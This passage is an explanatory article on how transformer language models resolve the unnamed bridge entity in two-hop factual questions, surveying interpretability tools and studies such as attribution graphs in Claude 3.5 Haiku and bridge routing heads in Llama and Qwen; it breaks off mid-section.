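# How transformer language models work out which entity a multi-hop question refers to

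## The question, the candidates and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Most current ones use a design called the transformer. Training stores many facts in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model uses these facts to complete a simple prompt such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A multi-hop question chains several facts together. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" has the same answer as the simple prompt, but it describes Stevie Wonder without naming him. Researchers have spent several years studying how a model identifies the entity from such a description, and why it sometimes identifies the wrong one.

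### One question, taken apart

The example and notation come from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). A fact is a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity. A two-hop question chains two facts, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), and asks for e3 without naming e2.

| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | source entity, which the question names | "Superstition" |
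| r1 | first relation | singer |
| e2 | bridge entity, which the question describes but does not name | Stevie Wonder |
| r2 | second relation | mother |
| e3 | answer entity, which the question asks for | Lula |

The two relations can be written as functions, r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so the answer is r2(r1(e1)). This assumes that each relation has a single value, which is safe for mothers but less safe for singers, since two people can record the same song. Notation also varies between papers. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses o1 for the bridge, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) numbers entities from e0, so its bridge is e1.

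Other entities compete with the right ones. The model may apply the second relation to the source, the entity named in the question, instead of the bridge. When Li and colleagues asked for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, the model answered France, although the creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. The model can also give the bridge itself as the answer. Asked for the head of state of the country where ORLAN holds citizenship, LLaMA-2-7B answered only "France".

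The model might also pick the wrong singer. If it doesn't identify the song title precisely, it might settle on the singer of "Thriller" and name Michael Jackson's mother. Or it might get the right singer but the wrong relative, such as Stevie Wonder's father. In that case, as when it gives the bridge as the answer, the model has resolved the description correctly and goes wrong only at the second relation. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell from an unfamiliar wrong name which step failed.

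### Memory, text and shared names

The prompt doesn't contain any information about who sang "Superstition", so the model has to retrieve the singer, the bridge entity, from its parameters.

If the prompt first states that the mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula and that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, the model can find everything it needs in the text. If the prompt also names the singer of "Thriller" and that singer's mother, the text contains a second complete chain. This chain is made of distractors, which are entities and facts that fit the form of the question but are not the ones meant. The model then has to keep each mother linked to the right singer. Researchers call such a link between things stated together a binding.

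Shared names cause a different problem. Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher, so a question about Michael Jordan's university could refer to either, even though it gives the full name. The ambiguity can arise at e1, where the question uses a shared name, or at e2, where the model recalls one.

Real questions mix these situations freely, but the situations are worth distinguishing because a model may use one mechanism to retrieve a singer from its parameters and another to pick a singer out of a paragraph. Evidence about either mechanism is also of little use in explaining how the model tells two Michael Jordans apart.

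### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 32 of them in LLaMA 2 7B, 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing the insides of models, give the update that a layer performs. Leaving out some scaling steps, it is

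x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x stands for the vectors entering the layer. Both parts of the layer add their output to what is already there, so each position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, from layer to layer.

The attention part consists of many attention heads. A head scores how relevant each position is to the current one, then brings in information from those positions in proportion to their scores. It can use earlier positions but not later ones. The MLP part processes each position separately. Many researchers think of it as a memory that responds to a pattern in the vector by adding stored content to the stream. After the top layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

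The two most important positions in the example are the end of "Superstition" and the final word, "is". By the end of "Superstition", the model has already processed "The mother of the singer of", so it has all the information it needs to identify Stevie Wonder there. Attention heads could bring the word "singer" forward to that position, and MLP layers could add what they store about the song. Other heads could then carry the result to "is", where the model has to produce the answer. Researchers disagree about whether models do it this way.

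In a single forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Each layer reads what the layers below it have written, at its own position and at earlier ones. Suppose the residual stream first represents Stevie Wonder after layer 20, but the MLP of layer 12 stores his mother's name. Layer 12 can't use the representation of Wonder, even at later positions, because it reads only what layers 1 to 11 produced. The model therefore can't retrieve the name in this pass unless a layer above 20 stores a second copy. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a reason why a model that knows both facts can still fail.

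Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the timing directly. He took two-hop prompts, and at the end of the description ("the country of citizenship of" some person) he replaced the model's vector at a single layer with its vector from reading the correct country's name in a neutral sentence. The replacement helped at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and at layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B, but it failed at late layers. Where it helped, accuracy on the second hop rose from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent, close to the 22–34 percent the models reached when the prompt named the country.

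A model's one way around the limit is to write "Stevie Wonder" before it answers, as it does in a chain of thought. The name then enters the first layer as new input, and every layer can use it.

### Five tools

The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as though it came from the last layer. It multiplies the vector h by the unembedding matrix W and converts the result to probabilities, softmax(hW), to show which tokens rank highest. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to follow the bridge through a model trained for two-hop questions, where by layer 5 the bridge has a high probability at the position of the first relation. The method takes little compute and no training, but it assumes that middle layers encode things the way the last layer does, which is often untrue of early layers. It also gives probabilities for single tokens, while an entity's name may take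 several. Some researchers score only the first token of a name, which, as Li and colleagues point out, cannot separate "United Kingdom" from "United States".

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to translate one of its own internal vectors into text. The researcher copies the vector into the position of a placeholder at the end of a new prompt, such as a list of names with short descriptions, and the model generates a name and description for it. This works in early layers where the logit lens mostly fails. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", Ghandeharioun and colleagues first got Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and Alexander only in later layers. They caution that the rest of the forward pass can add information that the copied vector did not hold. The scoring can also be lenient. Biran and colleagues tried every target layer, sampled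 three continuations each time, and counted the bridge as present if any of them named it.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's vectors, such as which of fifty singers a prompt describes. Probing gives an accuracy figure for each layer, but it requires labelled examples and a fixed list of answers. A high score shows that the probe can extract the information from the vectors, but does not establish that the model uses it.

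Activation patching changes the model's computation. A researcher runs the model on the "Superstition" prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the "Thriller" prompt and overwrites one state with its counterpart from the first run. If the answer shifts towards Lula, that state was enough to carry the difference. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original answer needed the state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other. For example, when an output needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing. Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Here both the song and the singer differ, so a successful patch at the end of the title might carry only the title, not the singer's identity. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*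 (2023) reports that different choices of metric and altered prompt can lead to different conclusions.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, to test how the model's output changes. A related method, attention knockout, blocks one position from attending to another. If the model can no longer produce the answer, the answer depended on what was removed, although a crude removal can also push the model into states it never normally enters. A component may still matter even if the answer survives its removal, because other components can compensate. McGrath and colleagues, whose result Heimersheim and Nanda cite, found that such backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

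### Decodable and used

The logit lens, Patchscopes and probes are decoding methods. They show that a researcher can read an entity from a model's hidden state, but not that the model used the entity to reach its answer. Much of the disagreement about multi-hop questions is over when researchers can infer use from decoding. A model may represent Stevie Wonder when it reads "Superstition" simply because the two are associated, and reach the answer, Lula, by some other path.

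Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show how wide the gap can be between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream (its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task), yet removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. The models may still use depth, since further interventions suggested that it helps to steer the attention. These tiny models matching brackets are also very different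 from a large language model recalling facts about singers.

A state can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects and finds such states in the middle layers: patching them changes the model's count. So a probe's failure to find Stevie Wonder in a state does not prove that he plays no part in the model's answer.

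The nearest case in language models involves competing values in the prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials where the model gave the wrong candidate. In one condition, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times chance. The model may have kept both candidates to the end and chosen the wrong one, or the correct value may have been present without influencing the choice. The probe result fits both explanations, and distinguishing them requires changing the model's internal state and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

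### Three views and four questions

Biran and colleagues support the identify-then-use view, in which the model works out the bridge entity in its earlier layers and then uses it to find the answer in later ones. Liu and colleagues put forward the late-selection view, in which early MLP layers recall many related entities at once, sometimes including the answer, and later attention layers select among them. On the shortcut view, the model often goes straight from the source entity or the question's wording to the answer, through an association learned in training, without relying on the bridge entity. A single model could use all three routes on different questions, and Biran and colleagues expect that other routes exist besides theirs. The dispute is mostly about which route produces the answer, and when.

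The views give different explanations for why a model that has learned both facts fails to combine them. If the model identifies the bridge entity and then uses it, the failure probably occurs because the bridge emerges above the layers that hold the second fact. If the model selects the entity late, either the right entity was too weakly represented or the selection went wrong. If the model takes shortcuts, it never combines the facts, so we would expect it to fail where no direct association links the source to the answer, or where a misleading one does.

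It is harder to predict from any of the views how a model separates candidates in a text, because the model doesn't have to recall anything. It is unclear whether it chooses one singer before looking for a mother, or keeps both singer-mother pairs and chooses at the end. Shared names raise a similar question. The model might choose one Michael Jordan while it is still reading the name, or keep both as candidates until the rest of the question rules one out. A model that relies on shortcuts would tend to favour whichever Jordan its training data linked most strongly with the wording.

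Naming the bridge entity helps, whether the user puts "Stevie Wonder" in the question or the model writes it first, and each view explains this differently. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) conjectures that writing the bridge out gives the model a clear representation of it early enough to retrieve the second fact, as the identify-then-use view would predict. On the late-selection view, the name would help by leaving fewer candidates to choose from. On the shortcut view, the name turns the question into a one-hop question, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and the model may well have learned a direct association for it in training.

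## The view that a model identifies the unnamed entity and then uses it

On the identify-then-use view, a model often answers the "Superstition" question as a person probably would, by working out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother's name. Decoding Wonder from the model can't confirm that the model uses him to find the answer. A better test is to replace the model's representation of Wonder with one of Michael Jackson, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the model names Jackson's mother. Looking up the mother of the represented singer would produce that answer, which a memorised link between the song and Wonder's mother, Lula, could not. Researchers have run such experiments with states and countries in place of singers, and the results are the best evidence for the view.

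### An early test on 45,595 prompts

The first attempts were less direct. In 2024, Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts, from facts about well-known entities in the public database Wikidata. The prompts fall into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and each is paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity. The researchers ran the prompts on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

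For the first hop, they took the model's vector at the end of the description, the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and applied the logit lens to it. Their internal entity recall score is the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name:

EntRec at layer l = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) W), read at the entry for the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model also applies before producing its own output. A famous name might score well on any prompt about music, so Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts instead of relying on the score alone. They changed either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") so that the description no longer fitted Wonder, then counted how often the original prompt gave Wonder the higher score. Chance would be 50 percent. In the 7B model,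 the original prompt gave the higher score 71 percent of the time at the best layer when the song changed, and 63 percent when the relation changed. Both figures were higher in the larger models.

The 71 percent figure comes from layer 31, the model's last (layers are numbered from 0), so no later layer can use its output. At that layer, the score is also just the model's estimate of how likely "Stevie" is to be the next word after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". The peak for the changed relation is lower, but it falls at layer 20, where later layers can still use the singer's identity.

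To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues altered the internal state to raise the recall score, then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in about 60 percent of cases, where chance is again 50 percent. Both effects appeared together in about 40 percent of cases, against 25 percent by chance. These averages don't show that the second hop uses the result of the first, because two unrelated effects with rates of 70 and 60 percent would coincide 42 percent of the time. But for up to 23 percent of the 52 question types, or about a dozen, both effects appeared in more than 80 percent of the prompts.

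The first-hop rate improved clearly from 7B to 70B, while the second-hop rate and the combined rate stayed roughly flat. Yang and colleagues did not test why, and suggested only that the architecture or the pretraining might impose a limit. One plausible explanation is that a larger model knows more singers, which helps the first hop, but may still identify the singer too late for the second hop, a problem that Biran and colleagues later described. The figures could also understate what the models do, because the measurement covers one layer and one position at a time, and Yang and colleagues expected the computation to spread over several.

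### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely matches the ideal test. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers Austin. The bridge entity is Texas, which the prompt never mentions.

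Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a kind of word. The researchers built a replacement model by substituting these features for the MLP neurons, keeping the original model's attention patterns, and adding an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce on a given prompt. They then used this model to compute an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. They pruned the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.

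In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which push the model to name a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote Austin. The graph also shows Dallas contributing directly to Austin without going through Texas, so the model uses both the two-step route and the memorised association on the same prompt.

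All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features stayed active. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features directly, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The model evidently keeps the state and the instruction to name a capital separate until late in the computation.

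Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represent California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento. The prompt still said Dallas, and no direct association leads from Dallas to Sacramento, so the model must have looked up the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted. Other replacements also changed the answer, although places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into a computation already set up for states.

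The swap shows that Haiku has a working route from a represented state to its capital, and that this route can override the direct link when the intervention is strong enough. It doesn't measure how much each route contributes to the answer "Austin" when nobody intervenes. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the intervention method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on other features agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in Haiku's output.

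It is also unclear how typical the Dallas example is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases, which they call existence proofs, come from that quarter. State capitals are also among the most frequently repeated facts in training data, and a model may handle a question about an obscure singer's mother quite differently.

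### The same steps in ordinary neurons

The clear route through Texas might be partly an artefact of the replacement model, whose features only approximate Haiku. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question directly through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with public weights, so they didn't have to train a second network or account for an error term.

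Their attribution method runs the model normally, then works backwards from the five highest-scoring next words, treating the nonlinear steps as linear to estimate each neuron's contribution. They kept every neuron whose contribution reached 0.5 percent of those words' combined score, which left 257 neurons for Dallas. They then hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed most meaningful. These fell into six groups that match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The two Texas neurons are in layers 6 and 21, the "say a capital" neurons in layers 17 to 23, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31, at the top of the model.

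The researchers then steered each group, multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the five changes fitted the groups' labels. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

Arora and colleagues also scaled a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation on all 50 questions in the set. In most of the questions, this was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. So the model tends to give the bridge entity when an intervention disrupts the second step, as the identify-then-use view predicts. This resembles the error in which a model answers "France" when asked for a French head of state. The result isn't decisive, because Texas is also strongly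 associated with Dallas, and a disturbed model might answer "Texas" for that reason.

The agreement between the two studies is not entirely independent, because Arora and colleagues knew the six categories before they selected their neurons. The labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas, so either could just as well be in the Texas group. The study's steering results are more reliable because they don't depend on the labels being exact.

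### Heads that pick out a country

If the model identifies the bridge entity at an earlier position, attention heads have to move that information to the position where the model answers. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a very small group of heads that seem to do this in Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google.

The experiments use puzzles instead of questions. The model reads a list such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and must continue it with Ottawa. It has to infer from the earlier pairs that each city goes with the capital of its country. The word "Canada" never appears. Other puzzles start from a university or a landmark, and some ask for the country's telephone code instead of its capital. The data cover more than 40 countries, with at least ten cities, universities and landmarks for each. The model's accuracy is high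 when the prompt contains 20 worked pairs.

The key experiment copies the output of attention heads between puzzles that need different kinds of answer. One puzzle lists places with telephone codes and ends with Oshawa. Another lists places with capitals and ends with Florence, so the right answer is Rome. When the researchers copied the output of heads 30 and 31 of layer 24 at the final position from the first puzzle into the second, the model shifted towards Ottawa. The copied output can't simply have carried the first puzzle's answer, because that answer was a telephone code. The model combined Canada, from the first puzzle, with the second puzzle's request for a capital.

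The most detailed measurements are for a patch from university-and-code puzzles into city-and-capital puzzles. The capital of the copied country was among the model's top ten predictions in at least 73 percent of cases and was its top prediction in more than 40 percent. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

The two heads could encode either the country or just the university, in which case later layers would work out the country. To find out which, the researchers compared the heads' outputs on 120 prompts whose bridge was either Italy or Spain. The outputs were similar when the country matched, whether the prompt began with a city, a university or a landmark, and whatever type of answer was required. This suggests that the heads encode the country rather than the individual place. Other heads, most of them in deeper layers, distinguish between capitals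 and telephone codes. Their outputs stay similar even when shuffled examples break the link between place and answer, so they appear to track only the type of answer. MLP layers above layer 24 show much the same pattern at the final position. The country comes first and the requested attribute after it, which matches the view.

With only two worked examples, the heads' outputs already distinguish between countries to some degree, but patching them affects the answer much less. In about 30 percent of cases the copied country's capital still ranked around 1,000th or worse, whereas with 20 examples it fell outside the top ten in only 27 percent. At two examples, a researcher can therefore read the country from heads that have little influence on the answer, which is another case where decoding an entity does not show that the model uses it. The 2B version of Gemma 2 has a weaker, noisier version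 of the same mechanism and much lower accuracy. The mechanism also appears in puzzles that link products, founders and headquarters through an unnamed company, although the 27B model solved fewer of them.

Twenty worked examples give the model a strong cue to go from place to country to capital. These heads may matter less when the prompt is a bare question, which lacks that cue.

### Bridge routing heads

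In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for heads with a similar role in ordinary two-hop questions and in larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They define a bridge routing head as one that carries an already identified bridge into the final answer. To test whether a model uses the same heads in different languages, they posed each question in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

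Their data contain 82,020 chains from Wikidata, such as Stephen Harper to Canada to Ottawa. To rule out errors caused by missing knowledge, they kept a question in a given language only if the model knew both single facts in that language (here, Harper's country of citizenship and Canada's capital). To rule out shortcuts, they also required the model to fail, in all five languages, on two truncated questions: "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?" and a version that leaves Harper out. A model that answers "Ottawa" to either one doesn't need to identify Canada. Of the 10,059 English questions that passed this filter for Llama, the model answered only 3,538 correctly, so it failed on about 65 percent despite knowing both facts.

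The search for heads rests on a comparison between three questions:

- first hop (FH): the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper;
- two-hop (TH): the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper;
- second hop (SH): the capital of Canada.

A head that delivers the bridge should matter on the first two, where the model has to work out Canada, and not on the last, where the question supplies it. Kim and colleagues estimated a head's importance on each question by imagining a volume control m on its output, set at 1, and computing how sharply the model's loss would change as the control moves: I = |∂L/∂m|. They then converted each importance to a z-score, which tells how many standard deviations the head lies above or below the average of all 5,120 heads. The bridge routing score is

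BRS = z(FH) + z(TH) − z(SH)

Two invented heads show what the formula rewards.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| z(FH), first hop | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| z(TH), two-hop | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| z(SH), second hop | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| BRS | 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 3.3 | 1.0 + 2.5 − 2.8 = 0.7 |

Head B matters more than head A on the two-hop question, but it matters just as much when the question names Canada, so it probably helps to retrieve or output capitals in general. Head A scores far higher because it matters only when the model has to find the country.

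For each language, Kim and colleagues took the top-scoring heads (10 percent in Llama and 13 percent in Qwen). They kept the heads that appeared in all five lists, 191 in Llama and 175 in Qwen. They then replaced each head's output with its average and kept only those whose replacement made the correct answer less likely. This left 70 general routing heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. Routing heads as a whole cluster around layers 14 to 38 of 80 in Llama, while in Qwen the main peak comes later, in layers 47 to 57.

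They also formed a separate set for each non-English language from the remaining heads. Each set has between 8 and 31 heads in Llama and between 28 and 87 in Qwen. The sets barely overlap. On a scale from 0 (no shared heads) to 1 (identical sets), the average overlap was 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. If they identified the heads correctly, a model that answers the same question in Korean and Spanish relies on some heads common to both languages and others specific to each.

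### Removing the heads and turning them up

Kim and colleagues next ablated all the general heads together and measured the rise in loss (the negative log probability of the right answer) on two-hop questions the models had answered correctly. Across the four non-English languages and both models, the loss rose by 0.84 to 2.07. Ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053. A rise of 2.07 divides the typical probability of the right answer by about eight (e^2.07 ≈ 7.9), a rise of 0.84 divides it by a little over two, and a rise of 0.053 lowers it by about 5 percent. Ablating the language-specific heads raised the loss less, by 0.08 to 0.33 in Llama and 0.50 to 0.93 in Qwen.

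The large difference partly reflects how Kim and colleagues chose the heads. They included a general head only if removing it individually made correct answers less likely, but they did not screen the random heads this way. They also ran the group ablation only on two-hop questions. Removing the same heads while the model answers a one-hop question such as "What is the capital of Canada?" would be a sharper test, because the model should not need heads that only deliver the bridge.

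In the opposite experiment, amplification, Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The correct English answers showed that the model could combine the two facts. As the model processed each question in the other language, they multiplied the output of the general heads by 1 + α without changing the model's parameters. Doubling the output (α = 1) corrected the following share of the models' failures.

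| Language | Llama: failures tested | Llama: corrected | Qwen: failures tested | Qwen: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 519 | 41.0% | 244 | 23.0% |
| Chinese | 489 | 51.5% | 79 | 31.7% |
| Japanese | 420 | 51.7% | 209 | 12.0% |
| Spanish | 582 | 36.9% | 472 | 34.8% |
| Random heads | | 10.2% | | 5.4% |

This is a striking result, at least in Llama, for a change that involves no training and alters fewer than 2 percent of a model's heads. It suggests that in many failures the model had what it needed, but something about the balance between its components kept it from the right answer. Smaller increases also worked, with Llama correcting 22 to 29 percent at α = 0.25. In Spanish the gains levelled off at α = 0.5, and Kim and colleagues don't know why. They also tried amplifying the language-specific heads on all of a language's failures, which corrected 4.8 to 17.2 percent.

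Doubling the output also makes some correct answers wrong. On questions the models had originally answered correctly, accuracy fell to 89.5 percent in Llama and 87.3 percent in Qwen. On a mixed set of 400 questions, half of which the models had originally answered incorrectly, Llama gained 90 correct answers and lost 22, while Qwen gained 57 and lost 24. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 1.6 points for Llama and 0.5 points for Qwen.

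### Do these heads carry the bridge?

The interventions show that the general heads matter to two-hop answers, but it is much less certain that they carry the bridge. The first reason for doubt is the score used to rank them. Kim and colleagues compared it with simpler versions and found that the two-hop term alone ranks the heads almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.962. This is probably because the first-hop and second-hop questions are both simple factual questions that depend on much the same heads, so z(FH) and z(SH) roughly cancel and leave z(TH). The correlation falls to 0.328 when only the first-hop term is dropped, which fits this explanation.

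Kim and colleagues argue that the two extra terms are still useful because they narrow the selection. The two-hop term alone selects 305 candidates in Llama instead of 191, and 291 in Qwen instead of 175, and these larger sets contain 84 to 89 percent of the original candidates. That is a fair defence of the narrower selection, but the heads within it depend heavily on the weights in the formula. Doubling the weight of the second-hop term should make the score stricter about the property it is meant to detect, yet the resulting candidate sets retain only 27 to 28 percent of the original general heads. If the general heads were a natural group whose function is to deliver the bridge, a stricter version of the same test should have recovered more of them.

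A second gap is that nobody looked for the bridge in the general heads, which produce the largest effects. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to check only the language-specific heads, and their check was lenient. They examined the hidden state of the whole layer containing each head, and passed the head if the bridge appeared in even one trial. When they required at least three successes, no heads passed in Llama's Chinese and Spanish sets, and only 1 of 8 passed in its Korean set. In Qwen's Korean set, 49 of 87 passed.

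The third difficulty is explaining why amplification works. Kim and colleagues describe the failures as cases where the model gives the routing heads too little weight. This suggests that the heads' output is weaker when the model fails, but its size differs by only about 1 percent between successes and failures. They acknowledge that the heads might instead be sending a signal of normal strength in a slightly wrong direction, and that their data cannot distinguish this from other explanations. The heads might also work normally while a competing signal elsewhere, perhaps a distractor or a direct association, is too strong. Doubling the heads' output could then outweigh the competing signal without repairing whatever went wrong.

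The general heads were not just responding to the same English words each time. The questions kept the source entity's name in English in every language, but when Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with translated names, they recovered about 70 percent of the original candidates in both models, with similar rankings overall.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that a small, partly shared set of heads is important for combining two facts. To show that those heads transport the bridge, researchers would need a patch like the one in Gemma. They would copy a head's output from a question whose bridge is Canada into one whose bridge is France and check whether the answer becomes Ottawa.

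### Bridge-related heads come earlier

If a model identifies the bridge entity and then uses it, the attention heads involved in finding the bridge should tend to be in earlier layers than those involved in producing the answer. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 Large, an old and small model with 36 layers and 720 heads, using 100 two-hop cases. One case links Fernando Santos to Portugal and Portugal to its head of state, Marcelo de Sousa. Each case has a counterpart with a different source entity, such as Lionel Messi, for whom the bridge is Argentina and the answer is Javier Milei.

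The researchers ran the model on the Messi prompt, restored a single head's output from the Santos prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved back:

effect = (restored − altered) / (original − altered)

For the bridge, each term is the model's score for Portugal minus its score for Argentina. Suppose this difference is 5 on the Santos prompt and −3 on the Messi prompt, and restoring one attention head raises the latter to −2.6. The effect is the increase of 0.4 divided by the gap of 8 between the two prompts, or 5 percent. The effect on the final answer is calculated the same way from the scores for the two heads of state.

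Fifty-four heads had an average effect of at least 1 percent on the bridge or the answer. Zhao and colleagues called a head bridge-dominant if its effect on the bridge was more than twice its effect on the answer, and final-dominant if the reverse was true. They found 14 bridge-dominant heads with a median layer of 23, and 9 final-dominant heads with a median layer of 31. If the labels had nothing to do with depth, a gap that large would arise about 1.6 percent of the time. The other 31 heads contributed substantially to both the bridge and the answer, so the model has no clean division between a bridge stage and an answer stage.

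Zhao and colleagues also used different questions to measure the two effects. They measured the bridge effect on the one-hop question about Santos's country of citizenship, which the model has to answer with "Portugal", and the final effect on the full two-hop question. A bridge-dominant head therefore helps the model output "Portugal" when asked for it, but it may do something else, or nothing, when Portugal is only an intermediate step. The eight-layer gap is consistent with the identify-then-use view, but it could also arise because the one-hop question is easier.

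Zhao and colleagues used these findings to improve knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining the whole model. Editing also tests whether a model passes through the bridge. If it does, changing Santos's citizenship should change the head of state that the model gives for his country, whereas a memorised link from Santos to Marcelo de Sousa would survive the edit. When GPT-2 Large was edited with ROME, a standard method that modifies MLP storage, it answered only 17.3 percent of the two-hop questions in line with the new fact. Zhao and colleagues instead traced the components that contribute to answering a two-hop prompt and updated only those, training on the single changed fact. This raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 67.9 percent. In a separate comparison on 1,000 cases, which also included longer chains, their method reached 67.7 percent, against 39.3 percent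 when they updated the whole model, 26.0 percent when they updated only the MLP layers and 15.1 percent when they updated random connections.

After edits to the first fact in a chain, the new bridge also became much easier to decode, with its median rank under the logit lens at the final layer improving from 1,072 to 34. The model therefore represents the new bridge more strongly and answers more questions in line with the changed fact, as expected if it identifies the bridge and uses it to reach the answer. However, editing also alters the components that handle two-hop prompts, so the result shows that GPT-2 Large can learn to carry a new fact through the chain but is weaker evidence of how often it did so before the edits.

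## The view that a model recalls several entities at once and selects among them late

In GPT-2 Large, Zhao and colleagues found more heads that contributed to both the bridge and the answer than heads that specialised in either. On the late-selection view, this overlap is normal. On this view, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can raise the scores of many related names at once, including Texas and Austin, and choose among them in its later layers, without first settling on Texas. The idea came from research on questions that involve only one fact.

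### Adding up partial evidence

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes the recall of a single fact as a two-stage process. When a model processes a subject such as the Colosseum, its early MLP layers add many related attributes to the vector at that position. Attention heads in later layers then extract the attribute that answers the question. When attention ranked the right attribute first, that attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just passing on the top candidate. Extraction also depended on the first stage, since giving the heads the subject's vector from an earlier layer cut successful extractions by up to half.

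Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the extraction stage more closely, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each head and MLP layer adds directly to the score of each possible next word. They also split each head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject ("The Colosseum") and the part that comes from the relation ("is in the country of").

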